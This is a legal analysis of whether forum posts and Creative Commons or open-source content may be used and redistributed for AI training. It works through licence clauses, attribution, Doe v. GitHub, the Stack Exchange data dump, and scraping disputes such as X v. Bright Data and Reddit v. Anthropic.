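Ginsburg explains why the choice of court matters as much as the choice of law. A court that treats the scope of a licence as a contract question applies the law named in the terms, while a court that treats it as a copyright question applies the law of each country where someone uses the work. A company can therefore name a court that treats it as a contract question. A French statute prevents this for composers of film music by letting them sue in France whatever their contract says, but it doesn't mention people who post on forums.

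Consumers also have protection against clauses that dictate where they must sue or which law applies. When Facebook argued that a French user had to sue in California, a Paris court held the clause requiring this unfair (Moritz, *Le caractère abusif de la clause attributive de compétence aux juridictions californienne*). In *VKI v Amazon* (2016), the CJEU ruled that a choice-of-law clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only the named law applies. The UK Act applies despite a choice of foreign law if the contract has a close connection with the UK.

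An American choice-of-law clause still governs most questions about the licence a professional user grants, and an American court would probably apply it to a French consumer too. It may also discourage users from suing if they don't know that they can do so at home.

### What happens to a paid sublicence

If a court finds Ana's clause unfair after the forum has sold her posts to Company C, C arguably has no valid sublicence. A sublicence can't grant more rights than the licence behind it, even if the buyer acted in good faith, and in *Gutiérrez Naranjo* (2016) the CJEU held that courts must treat an unfair term as if it had never existed. The German ruling that let a sublicence survive the end of the main licence doesn't help C, because the main licence in that case was valid to begin with.

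C has several answers. Under the Directive, an unfair term does not bind the consumer in her contract with the business, and C is not a party to that contract. A judgment won by an association concerns particular wording and is directed at the platform, so C could say that the posts it bought were covered by a different version of the terms. Finally, C could argue that the forum must have had some permission, because otherwise it could not lawfully have shown the posts to anyone.

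The last answer is correct but helps C little. If the clause is invalid, a court may still infer permission for what the forum needs to do, such as storing and displaying posts, but that doesn't require selling them for training. The point about different versions could defeat some claims, at least until a court has examined the later wording. C's first answer is the weakest, because C needs Ana's consent and a term that doesn't bind her can't provide it. No European court appears to have ruled on this for a data deal, but the better view is that if the clause is invalid, so is C's sublicence. C would then need one of the exceptions for text and data mining.

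If the court only reads the clause narrowly, the sublicence stays valid within the narrower limits. C could perhaps use the posts in a search tool for the forum, but not in a model of its own.

Even with a valid sublicence, C might owe the author money in Germany. Under section 32a of the Copyright Act, an author can claim a further share if her pay is disproportionately low compared with the proceeds from her work. If a later licensee earned those proceeds, she can claim directly from that licensee. Ginsburg reads the EU's 2019 copyright directive as excluding platform licences from its similar rules, because its recitals protect free licences. The German exemption is narrower and covers only free licences granted to everyone, so it does not cover a licence to one platform. But the author's share would be tiny, because one trail report contributes so little to a model.

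### Ana's clause in a French court

Ana lives in Lyon and hikes for pleasure, so she is a consumer. If the forum targets French users, she can ask a French court to review the clause, regardless of which law the terms specify. The 2012 version limited use to operating, promoting and improving the service, for as long as her post stayed up. That is more precise than Twitter's licence, but it specifies no territory and few rights. A court that followed the Twitter ruling could well strike it down.

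Invalidity might make no difference to a sale to Company C, because the 2012 clause probably didn't cover the sale anyway. It matters more for a report Ana posted after the forum had added its sentence on AI training. That wording supports C, so she would have to show that the term is unfair or doesn't meet the French formalities.

The applicable law also depends on where C copied her report. If C copied it on servers in France, French law determines whether C infringed her copyright. If C did everything in Virginia, American copyright law, including fair use, applies to those copies even if a French court hears the case. An American court might not consider the French objections to the clause.

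UFC-Que Choisir could do part of this work for Ana by suing the forum over its terms. If it won, the forum would have to change the terms for French users, but the ruling would not remove Ana's report from C's training data. She would need her own claim against C to get it removed.

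## Posts under Creative Commons and open-source licences

A user who licenses posts only to a forum does not give anyone else permission to copy them. On Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and much of GitHub and Flickr, users also license their posts to the public. Anyone, including a dataset publisher, may use those posts if they follow the licence's conditions.

### Two permissions for one post

Someone who answers a question on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, gives two permissions. The first, in the terms of service, lets the company copy, distribute and commercially exploit the answer permanently. The second is a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the answer if they credit its author and put any adaptation they share under the same licence. According to Stack Overflow's *What is the license for the content I post?*, answers from before 8 April 2011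 are under version 2.5 of the licence, those from then until 1 May 2018 are under 3.0, and later ones are under 4.0.

Both permissions are non-exclusive, so neither limits the other. The company can rely on the first when it sells answers to a model developer. A dataset publisher can rely on the second and needs no sublicence or other permission from the company, because under CC BY-SA the author offers the licence directly to everyone who receives a copy. AFP and Newsweek, by contrast, had trouble showing that a platform had sublicensed a picture to them.

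Wikipedia's contributors also use CC BY-SA, and they agree in advance that a link to the article is enough credit. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the owner of each project, or repository, chooses a licence, such as the permissive MIT licence or the stricter GPL. GitHub's terms separately let other users view a public repository and copy it within GitHub. If the owner chose no licence, the public gets only that permission, which doesn't cover publishing the code in a dataset.

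Flickr reserves all rights by default but lets users choose a Creative Commons licence for each photo. In 2019 it became known that IBM had used about a million Creative Commons photos from the site to train facial recognition systems. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the licences, says IBM didn't ask the photographers or the people in the pictures for permission. A photographer who chooses an open licence gives up the right to be asked about uses within its conditions, but the people in the pictures keep any privacy rights they have, because a copyright licence doesn't deal with privacy.

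The photographer also cannot take the licence back, as Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, points out. If a Flickr user switches a photo to "all rights reserved", people who already have it under the open licence may keep using it. A careful publisher therefore records which licence it found and when.

### Conditions and promises

If a publisher leaves out the credit, the author's remedy depends on whether the licence made credit a condition of the permission or the publisher only promised to give it. Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source project for controlling model trains. A competitor, Matthew Katzer, copied files from it into a commercial product without the authors' names or the copyright notices, although the project's licence required both. The trial court treated these requirements as promises, which would have left Jacobsen with a contract claim.

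In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that the terms of an open-source licence were conditions on the permission to copy. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the copier did certain things, and under California law those words normally create a condition. Someone who copies without meeting a condition has no licence and may be infringing copyright. The court also rejected the idea that credit is worthless when the work is free, because credit can bring a project users and contributors.

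An author who gave a work away would struggle to prove a financial loss from a breach of contract. For infringement, a court can order the copying to stop and can award statutory damages if the author registered the work in time. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence condition infringes copyright only if the breach concerns one of the owner's exclusive rights. Distributing copies without the required credit should meet that test.

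A Creative Commons licence ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms. Version 4.0 restores their permission if they fix the violation within 30 days of discovering it, but versions 2.5 and 3.0 have no such rule.

### Collections and adaptations

Share-alike applies to adaptations, and a dataset may not count as one. Art Drauglis posted a photograph of a canal lock on Flickr under CC BY-SA 2.0, and Kappa Map Group printed it on the cover of an atlas it sold. Drauglis argued that the company had to put the atlas under the same licence. In *Drauglis v. Kappa Map Group* (2015), a federal court in Washington held that the atlas was a collection containing the photograph, not a work derived from it, so share-alike did not extend to the maps. The court also held that a back-cover credit with the photographers' names and the abbreviation "CC-BY-SA-2.0" was sufficient.

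On this reasoning, a publisher can combine unaltered Stack Overflow answers with its own notes and license the notes however it likes, while the answers stay under CC BY-SA. If the publisher translates or rewrites the answers, the results are adaptations, which it must also share under CC BY-SA. Under version 4.0, changing a work's technical format never creates an adaptation. This should cover stripping out web formatting or converting text into the numerical units that language models process.

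EU database rights are an exception. If someone with a database right licenses a database under CC BY-SA 4.0 and another person puts a substantial part of it into a new database of their own, share-alike can apply to the whole new database. The author of a single answer has no such right, and American companies generally can't acquire one, so the exception matters more for collections that European institutions have licensed.

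### Training and model output

According to a Creative Commons primer for AI developers, the conditions of its licences apply only where copyright law requires permission. If a statutory exception or fair use covers the training, the developer does not have to follow the conditions. Where permission is required, attribution and share-alike apply only once someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. The non-commercial condition applies to every use that requires permission, including private use.

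The table applies this reading to uses that need permission.

| Condition | Publishing posts as a dataset | Training in private | Releasing a model or its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (BY) | credit each author | no credit required | credit if it contains protected parts of a post |
| Share-alike (SA) | applies to rewritten or translated posts | doesn't apply | applies if the result is an adaptation |
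| Non-commercial (NC) | no commercial publication | no commercial training | no commercial release |
| No derivatives (ND) | unaltered posts only | doesn't apply | no release of adaptations |

The wording of version 4.0 supports Creative Commons' reading, since the clause on credit begins "If You Share". Company C could therefore copy all the answers on Stack Overflow to its servers and train on them without crediting anyone, even in a country with no exception for training. C has more freedom with these answers than with Ana's forum posts.

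Software licences differ on whether their conditions apply to copies that are never shared. Version 3 of the GPL lets people make and run copies without conditions as long as they don't pass them on. The MIT licence requires its notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software" and doesn't limit this requirement to shared copies. A developer who strips out the notices before training is arguably breaking the MIT licence even if the copies never leave its servers.

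Whether releasing a model also shares the posts it was trained on depends on what the model contains, and courts have disagreed about that. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a presentation by Hollich (2026) of Creative Commons, cites an English ruling that the image model Stable Diffusion does not store copies of works and a German ruling that OpenAI infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its model. Under the German approach, a company releasing a model that had memorised a Stack Overflow answer would be distributing that answer and would have to credit its author. If the model had only learned from the answer how to sort a list, the company would not have to give credit, because copyright doesn't protect the method.

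According to the primer, cautious developers could also follow a stricter practice, though it probably goes further than the law requires. They would link to the source of their training data, put models trained on share-alike material under the same licence, keep non-commercial material out of commercial models, and not train on no-derivatives material.

The term "non-commercial" is unclear. In 2014 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne considered a public broadcaster that had used a photograph under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. The court found the term ambiguous, resolved the ambiguity against the photographer and held that the licence covered the broadcaster. The broadcaster had still infringed by cropping out the credit, but the court valued a non-commercial licence at zero, so the photographer received no licence fee as damages. In the United States, the Second Circuit held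 in *Great Minds v. FedEx* (2018) that schools with a non-commercial licence could pay a copy shop to make their copies. By analogy, a university could probably store a non-commercial dataset with a commercial cloud company, but the licence wouldn't allow that company to train its own commercial model on the dataset.

### Contributors without credit

This reading of the licences leaves many contributors with no credit. In *Attribution Required*, Stack Overflow (2009) told users that the licensing was intentionally permissive but required attribution. In *Defending Attribution Required*, Stack Overflow (2010) welcomed commercial copying of its content and objected only to missing credit. Someone who answered questions on those terms may now find a chatbot giving similar answers without naming anyone.

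That is a good argument for changing the licences or the law, but a weaker one for reading the existing licences differently. They require credit when material is shared, and they expressly do not restrict statutory exceptions. An author can't use a copyright licence to demand credit for a use that needs no permission.

Creative Commons (2025) warned that choosing a stricter CC licence is not an effective way to prevent training and may stop uses that the author wants, such as translation. It kept to its general advice in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026), but conceded that licensing alone can't deal with everything AI has changed.

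In *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), Creative Commons argues that AI models fail to give credit because of design choices, not because it is impossible. It also argues that attribution must become a requirement of CC Signals, its planned framework for stating how AI may use a work. Public testing is due in 2027, according to *Advancing CC Signals* (2026).

A chatbot that looks up web pages before it answers can credit them with links, though *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) cites a study in which more than 30% of answers from leading search-enabled models had no attribution. Tracing an answer to particular training data is much harder. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) explains that the same information may appear in many places in the data, and that a developer who collected a web page may know its address but not who wrote each comment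 on it.

*Share Alike and ML*, a report on EU law, proposes a new licence that would permit training only if the developer passed share-alike obligations on to people who use the model. Such a licence could work only where developers need permission to train, and it wouldn't affect posts already under irrevocable licences.

### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public GitHub repositories. They alleged that Copilot could reproduce their open-source code without the names, notices and licence terms that came with it. They did not sue for copyright infringement. A likely reason is that they would have had to register their code first and then face a fair use defence.

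The programmers who sued over Copilot relied mainly on section 1202(b) of the DMCA, which forbids removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or the terms of a licence. In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of their other claims, including fraud and interference with contracts, as Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records. A year later he also dismissed the section 1202(b) claims, because the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. Their claims for breach of contract survived, according to the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2024). In September 2024 Tigar allowed an immediate appeal on the DMCA question. The law firm Venable (2024) noted that it was one of the first such appeals about AI.

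The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026). The court accepted that the programmers faced a real enough risk of harm to sue, but held that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes or alters the information on a copy of an existing work. By the programmers' own account, Copilot generates new code that never had the information. They also argued that the companies had removed it from the copies used for training, but the court refused to consider this "input" theory because they had raised it too late.

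The ruling does not protect every output. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group that supported GitHub in the appeal, acknowledges in *Doe v. Github* that close similarity can still be evidence that someone removed the information. The ruling ended only the DMCA claim. Two contract claims remain before the trial court, and no court in the case has decided whether training on open-source code breaches its licences.

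The decision does little to protect dataset publishers, because they distribute copies of existing posts. A publisher who deletes the authors' names before releasing the files much more clearly does what section 1202(b) describes. The authors would also have to show that the publisher knew, or had reason to know, that the deletion would make infringement easier or help conceal it. If they succeeded, they could claim between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. Most courts don't require copyright registration for such claims, so an author who hasn't registered a post might recover more for the deleted name than for the copied text.

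### Stack Exchange's data dump

One company runs Stack Overflow and its sister sites on other subjects, a network called Stack Exchange. From 2009 the company published its users' posts as a free download, known as the data dump. It stopped in March 2023 without an announcement. Its chief technology officer, Jody Bailey, later said it wanted to protect the data from misuse by companies building language models. DevClass reported that moderators who were already on strike added the dump's return to their demands. The company restored it that June.

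In July 2024 Stack Exchange moved its data dump from the Internet Archive to its own website. Users now had to request the files separately for each site, as moderators and users discussed in *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*. The conditions prohibited commercial use, redistribution and training language models, according to the page *Stack Exchange* by the volunteer preservation group Archive Team. The company had announced AI partnerships with Google and OpenAI earlier that year. heise online quoted a prominent member who complained that the company was still selling the data and just didn't want AI companies to get it for free.

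Archive Team considers such restrictions incompatible with CC BY-SA. That is right if the company distributes the posts under that licence, which forbids anyone who passes on the material from adding terms that restrict what recipients may do with it. However, users also give the company a broader permission that doesn't include this rule. The company could argue that it supplies the dump under that permission and may choose its own terms.

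A company that makes people promise not to redistribute its dump of user posts can't cancel the licence that the authors gave the public. Someone who makes that promise and publishes the dump anyway still has the authors' permission under copyright if they meet the conditions of CC BY-SA. At most, they have broken a contract with the company. The company may stop publishing the dump altogether, since no Creative Commons licence obliges anyone to supply copies.

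The data still circulates despite the restrictions. Seo and colleagues studied AI citations using a copy on the Internet Archive labelled 31 December 2025. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected about three million unanswered questions through the company's API and released 500 of them as a test for AI models.

The company has tried to change the public licence before. In September 2019 it announced that all posts, including old ones, were under CC BY-SA 4.0. Users objected that the company couldn't relicense work it didn't own, and it later adopted the division by date. Its rules on credit raise a similar problem. In 2010 it required people who republished answers to use direct links without the "nofollow" tag, an instruction to search engines to give a link no weight. The licence requires reasonable credit to the author, and a rule about search-engine tags doesn't seem to be part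 of that.

### A dataset of 10,000 answers

Suppose Ben gives up on Ana's forum and publishes 10,000 Stack Overflow answers instead. By date, 1,500 are under version 2.5, 5,500 under 3.0 and 3,000 under 4.0. A single "CC BY-SA 4.0" label on the dataset would be wrong for 7,000 of them, so Ben should store the details with each answer:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Author | trailcoder, with a link to the profile |
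| Source | the question's title and a link to the answer |
| Revision | third revision, 14 June 2016 |
| Licence | CC BY-SA 3.0, with a link to its text |
| Changes | "web formatting removed" |

He must also keep any copyright notices and warranty disclaimers that came with the answers. Version 4.0 lets him give the details by linking to a page that contains them, where reasonable, but the link becomes useless if someone deletes the answer. Storing the author's name is safer, unless the author asks him to remove it, which versions 3.0 and 4.0 allow.

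Users can edit each other's answers, so the licence version depends on the revision. If someone wrote an answer in 2010 and another user improved it in 2019, the two revisions are under different versions of the licence. Each post's timeline shows which version applies to each revision. Ben can't count on the dump for this information, because in July 2024 a user reported in *Last data dump is completely missing contentlicense for comments* that the licence field for comments had disappeared. He would have to work out the version from the date.

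Any difficulty ratings Ben adds should have their own label. If he has a model rewrite the answers in a uniform style, share-alike applies to any result that still contains the authors' expression. A text that combines answers from all three periods would have to be licensed under version 4.0 or later, because the older versions allow adaptations to be licensed under a newer version, but 4.0 doesn't allow them to be licensed under an older one.

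Company C can download the dataset and train on it privately without crediting anyone. If C republishes the dataset, it has to include the same details Ben has to include. If Ben had left out the names, C would still have permission, because that comes from the authors, not from Ben. But C would have to find 10,000 names before it could share the answers under the licence. Ben could regain his rights in the 3,000 newest answers by adding the names within 30 days of discovering the mistake. For the other 7,000, he might have to ask the authors to restore his rights.

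## Whether a platform can forbid redistribution by contract

Ana's forum can't sue Ben for infringing the copyright in her posts, because it holds only a non-exclusive licence. But its terms forbid scraping. Several platforms have relied on such terms in court, and American judges disagree about how far copyright law lets them do so. The forum first has to show that Ben agreed to the terms.

### When the terms bind a scraper

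Someone who opens an account normally clicks a button or ticks a box to accept the terms, and American courts usually enforce that kind of agreement. But many scrapers never log in, so a platform has to rely on "browsewrap" against them. Browsewrap terms are meant to bind anyone who uses the site and are typically linked at the bottom of the page.

In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to browsewrap terms just because the link was close to the buttons he had clicked. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), it required a conspicuous notice and an action, such as ticking a box, that clearly shows agreement. Neither ruling protects someone who actually knows the terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio sent automated queries every day to a database of website owners and saw the database's conditions only after each answer. The Second Circuit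 held Verio to those conditions because Verio knew them and kept sending queries.

In 2023, X sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. Bright Data had registered an account in 2016 but argued that it had ended the contract by closing the account. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Bright Data was still bound, because it knew X's terms banned scraping and accepted them by continuing to scrape. The court added that, under *Berman*, many other visitors should not be bound in this way.

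Whether Ben is bound therefore depends mostly on what he knew. He probably is bound if he had an account or continued after receiving a letter from the forum's lawyers, but probably not if he ran a script without an account and never opened the terms.

Even a scraper who is bound by a platform's terms may not have broken them. In January 2024, Meta lost a case against Bright Data because its terms covered only "use" of Facebook and Instagram, and the court held that scraping without logging in was not "use". In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, Guy Rub, a law professor at Ohio State University, calls this loss troubling for platforms but not disastrous, since they can write tighter terms.

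The forum could sue Company C, which may never have seen the terms, for tortious interference (deliberately causing someone else to break a contract). But Ben had already scraped the posts when C found them, so C didn't cause the breach. The claim would be much stronger if C had known about the ban and paid Ben to collect the posts.

California law also requires a breach to cause a loss. X's November 2024 terms set damages at $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in a day in breach of the terms, or 1.5 cents a post, to avoid arguments about the size of the loss. A court can refuse to enforce that amount if it is a penalty and not a reasonable estimate of the harm.

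### Express preemption and the extra element

Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if the material falls within the subject matter of copyright and the claimed right is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute a work. A claim survives if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from infringement. Deception can be such an element, but intent usually isn't, because the claim would still be about copying.

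The first condition also covers material that copyright doesn't protect. X argued that the condition didn't cover much of its data, such as lists of followers, because that data is too unoriginal for copyright. Alsup (2024) rejected this argument in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, a later order in the same case. Likewise, the forum couldn't avoid preemption by suing Ben only over trail lengths.

The harder question is whether a promise is an extra element. The leading case for treating it as one is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings, which it sold on CD-ROM. The consumer version came with a licence that prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the discs and sold access to the listings online at a lower price. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings and enforced the licence anyway. It reasoned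 that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who make it, so someone who found a disc in the street could ignore the licence.

On that reasoning, the forum can hold Ben to his promise if he made one, but the contract doesn't bind Company C, just as it wouldn't bind the person who found the disc.

The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius is a website that shows song lyrics under licence from their owners, and its terms forbade commercial copying. It suspected that Google was taking lyrics from its site, so it marked some of them with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. The marks appeared in Google's search results, but the court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because Genius was complaining only about copying. Like Ana's forum, Genius had no copyright in the lyrics.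 The decision is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2023.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, tends to side with *ProCD*, according to Rub. Scrapers sued there have therefore had more reason to argue a different form of preemption.

### Conflict preemption

Under conflict preemption, a court can refuse to enforce a contract claim when enforcement would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act, even if the claim isn't equivalent to copyright. Rub thinks this is the right test for standard terms because courts should consider whether a contract undermines copyright policy, not whether it resembles copyright.

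This analysis follows *In re Jackson* (2020), which did not involve a contract. The rapper Rick Ross had sampled 50 Cent's "In Da Club" on a free mixtape. 50 Cent, whose real name is Curtis Jackson, didn't own the copyright in that recording, so he sued over the use of his voice and stage name. Judge Leval weighed the state's interest in the claim against the damage the claim would do to the copyright system. The Second Circuit held the claim preempted because Jackson was mainly trying to control a recording that belonged to someone else.

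### X v. Bright Data

X sued Bright Data for improperly entering its computer systems and for copying and selling users' posts. Judge William Alsup dismissed both claims on 9 May 2024. He dismissed the claim about access because X hadn't described any real harm to its servers or explained how Bright Data had deceived it. He dismissed the claim about copying and selling posts because of conflict preemption.

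Alsup started from X's terms, under which users owned their posts and gave X only a non-exclusive licence. That licence gave X no power to stop others from copying the posts, so X had used a separate ban on scraping to give itself that power. Alsup called the result a "private copyright system" that competed with the one Congress had enacted.

X could have taken ownership of the posts or an exclusive licence to them. Alsup suggested that it didn't because this would have endangered the legal protections platforms have for material posted by others. In his view, X wanted to keep those protections and still charge for copying as an owner would.

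The order identifies three conflicts with the Copyright Act. The first is that the ban interferes with users' exclusive right to decide who copies their posts. This is the weakest of the three, because Ana could still email her photograph to Bright Data and license it, whatever X's terms said about scraping. X made this point when it amended its complaint, and Alsup answered only that X had now conceded that its users held the right to exclude others.

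The second conflict is that X's terms would require X's permission for copying that the statute allows as fair use. Rub considers this the crux of the decision and expects critics to object that fair use is only a defence to infringement, not a right that a contract can't take away. People often give up legal freedoms by contract. For example, an employee who signs a confidentiality agreement may lose the freedom to publish things that copyright would let anyone copy.

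Alsup's third conflict is that X would control material that copyright leaves free to everyone, such as usernames, likes and very short comments. But ProCD did the same with telephone numbers, and the Seventh Circuit allowed it. Alsup distinguished X's "massive regime of adhesive terms" from a contract negotiated between two experienced companies, though ProCD's licence was also a standard form. A better distinction is that ProCD's licence bound people who bought a disc, while X claims to bind everyone who looks at a public page. If almost every reader has agreed to X's terms, hardly anyone remains free to copy this material, as someone who found ProCD's disc in the street would have been free to copy its listings.

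The order does not rule out claims that protect something other than the market for posts, such as users' privacy. Alsup didn't think X was trying to do that, since it sold access to the same data and was "happy to allow" copying "so long as it gets paid".

### What survived when X amended its complaint

X tried again with much more detail about its servers. It said that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its traffic but sent 99% of the requests in some parts of the site. According to X, scrapers also requested old posts that users rarely read and that cost more to retrieve. X claimed that this slowed the service for human users and forced it to spend more than $100 million a year on extra capacity. It also alleged that nobody could scrape on Bright Data's scale without huge numbers of fake accounts.

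On 26 November 2024, Alsup let the claims about access go ahead, including one for trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone's property and here meant overloading X's servers. He again rejected the claims about copying and selling. X had added that, unlike Bright Data, it protected users' privacy and deleted posts on request, but Alsup found that these interests had little to do with X's claims. He compared X to a historian whose book consists partly of facts and other people's quotations. The historian might sue someone for breaking in to read the manuscript, but not for copying the facts and quotations.

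The distinction between access and copying may matter less when a court calculates damages. Alsup allowed X to argue, for the time being, that customers who used Bright Data's tools would otherwise have paid for X's own data service. If that argument succeeds at trial, X could recover lost data fees through a claim about access, even though it can't enforce its ban on copying. McCarthy (2025) points out in *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data* that a platform usually needs only one successful legal theory to get an injunction against a scraper, while the scraper has to defeat them all.

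Bright Data responded with competition claims, and in April 2025 Alsup refused to dismiss most of them. According to MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025), Alsup found that X's agreement barred its data customers from buying from any business that scrapes X. Such a term lets a platform restrict redistribution without suing the scraper, because it discourages buyers. But it affects only companies that want to keep doing business with the platform, and it now exposes X to liability.

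### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on 4 June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic had scraped its site to train its Claude models, and it made five claims under state law:

- breach of the user agreement
- unjust enrichment, a claim to recover gains that the defendant should not in fairness keep
- trespass to chattels
- interference with Reddit's contracts with its users
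- unfair competition

None of Reddit's claims against Anthropic was for copyright infringement. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, thought Reddit wanted to avoid copyright claims because they are harder to prove. Reddit also had no copyright to enforce in most of the posts.

On 3 July Anthropic moved the case to federal court, a step called removal. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025), it argued that three of the claims and parts of the unfair competition claim were copyright claims under other names. Reddit asked the court to send the case back to state court, and Judge Trina Thompson agreed in an order entered on 30 March 2026.

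Thompson accepted that Reddit's posts fall within the subject matter of copyright but found an extra element in every claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains that the user agreement restricts how visitors may access the site and protects its technical infrastructure, neither of which copyright does. For unjust enrichment and trespass, the extra element was that Anthropic had allegedly bypassed technical safeguards. For interference, it was the privacy of Reddit's users. For unfair competition, it included alleged deception, because Anthropic had said publicly that its crawler respects robots.txt but had allegedly ignored Reddit's.

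The remand order decides only which court hears the case, though some of its language sounds more decisive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, notes that Thompson wrote of having found that the user agreement binds Anthropic, and that Reddit had met its burden of proof on interference. But Thompson was relying on the allegations in Reddit's complaint, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain".

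The rules on removal also favoured Reddit. The party that moves a case to federal court has to justify the move, and the court must send the case back if there is any doubt. A defendant normally can't move a case just because it has a federal defence, so Anthropic needed "complete preemption", which treats the state claim itself as a federal one. The consultancy Capstone, in *Third-Party Web Scrapers Poised to Benefit from Growing AI Training Data Demand*, predicted the remand because complete preemption is harder to establish than the conflict preemption that defeated X's claims.

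Anthropic could not appeal the remand order, but it could raise preemption again in the state court. It did so in a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims on the ground that they would fail even if every alleged fact were true. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule, according to Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026). He does not appear to have ruled yet, so no court has decided whether Reddit's claims are valid.

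### Whether the two results can be reconciled

| Claim | X v. Bright Data, after amendment | Reddit v. Anthropic, remand order |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | access claim goes ahead, copying and selling claim preempted | not preempted |
| Interference with contracts | access claim goes ahead, copying and selling claim preempted | not preempted |
| Trespass to chattels | goes ahead | not preempted |
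| Unfair competition | goes ahead for unlawful and deceptive acts | not preempted |
| Unjust enrichment | preempted | not preempted |

The rulings differ largely because the judges had to answer different questions. Alsup was deciding whether X's claims could succeed, while Thompson was deciding whether Reddit's claims were so close to copyright that they belonged in federal court. Alsup relied on conflict preemption, an ordinary defence that could not have kept Reddit's case in federal court. A state judge could therefore agree with everything in Thompson's order and still dismiss part of Reddit's case for Alsup's reasons.

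Both judges also treat harm to servers and deception as matters outside copyright. Alsup named privacy as an interest that a platform might protect, and Reddit has made it central to its case.

Reddit's best argument is that a promise about how to behave on a website is different from a promise about copying. Copyright doesn't cover overloading a server, lying about a crawler or keeping posts that users have deleted. If Anthropic agreed to such limits, enforcing them takes nothing away from anyone else. Anthropic's best answer, in a court filing quoted by Bloomberg Law, was that "mere labels" don't change what the lawsuit is about. Reddit sells the same posts for the same purpose, and Anthropic could have copied them if it had bought a licence, so Reddit's real complaint seems to be that Anthropic didn't pay.

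Alsup and Thompson are harder to reconcile on unjust enrichment. Alsup treated it as a claim about copying and selling posts, while Thompson treated it as a claim about how Anthropic obtained them. A platform can describe almost any scraping in Thompson's way, because every scraper who ignores the terms has also entered the site without permission. If that is enough, a careful lawyer can avoid preemption by rewording the complaint. But a New York federal judge dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims against SerpApi and Perplexity as preempted, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026).

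The remedy Reddit seeks would be a better test of whether its claims differ from copyright claims than the names it gives them. They differ if Reddit asks for the cost of extra servers or for an order to respect deletions, but they closely resemble the claims that X lost if it asks for the licence fee that Anthropic didn't pay.

Neither case helps the forum much with Ben's dataset. Reddit accuses Anthropic of scraping and training, not of publishing posts for others to download. Distribution is one of the exclusive rights in the Copyright Act, so a contract claim against Ben for publishing Ana's report would be closer to a copyright claim than anything in Thompson's order. The forum would have a better chance with a claim about the scraping if Ben had slowed its servers or used fake accounts. Even if it won, it might recover only the cost of the scraping and not get the dataset taken down.

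The forum has a much stronger position against a company that buys its data. Alsup and Rub distinguish negotiated contracts from standard terms, so if Company C had signed an agreement not to pass the posts on, a court would probably enforce it.

### Contracts and database rights in the European Union

EU law has no equivalent of American preemption for these contracts. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), PR Aviation, which ran a Dutch price comparison site, had collected flight data from Ryanair's website. To reach the data, it had ticked a box accepting terms that prohibited automated extraction for commercial purposes. The Dutch courts found that neither copyright nor the database right protected the data, and PR Aviation argued that it was therefore free to use the data.

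The CJEU disagreed. The EU's 1996 database directive gives lawful users of a protected database certain freedoms, such as extracting insubstantial parts, that a contract can't remove. Those freedoms don't apply to databases the directive doesn't protect, so their owners may restrict users by contract, subject to national law. Oddly, this means the owner of an unprotected database can impose stricter terms than the owner of a protected one. The CJEU's reasoning is close to the opposite of Alsup's third point, which was that X couldn't use contracts to restrict the use of facts that copyright leaves free.

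National law determines whether Ben made a contract, a question *Ryanair* doesn't settle. Ticking a box is much better evidence of agreement than opening a page. If Ben acted as a private individual, he might also be a consumer and could challenge the scraping ban as unfair. Some statutes also void contractual bans on certain kinds of text and data mining.

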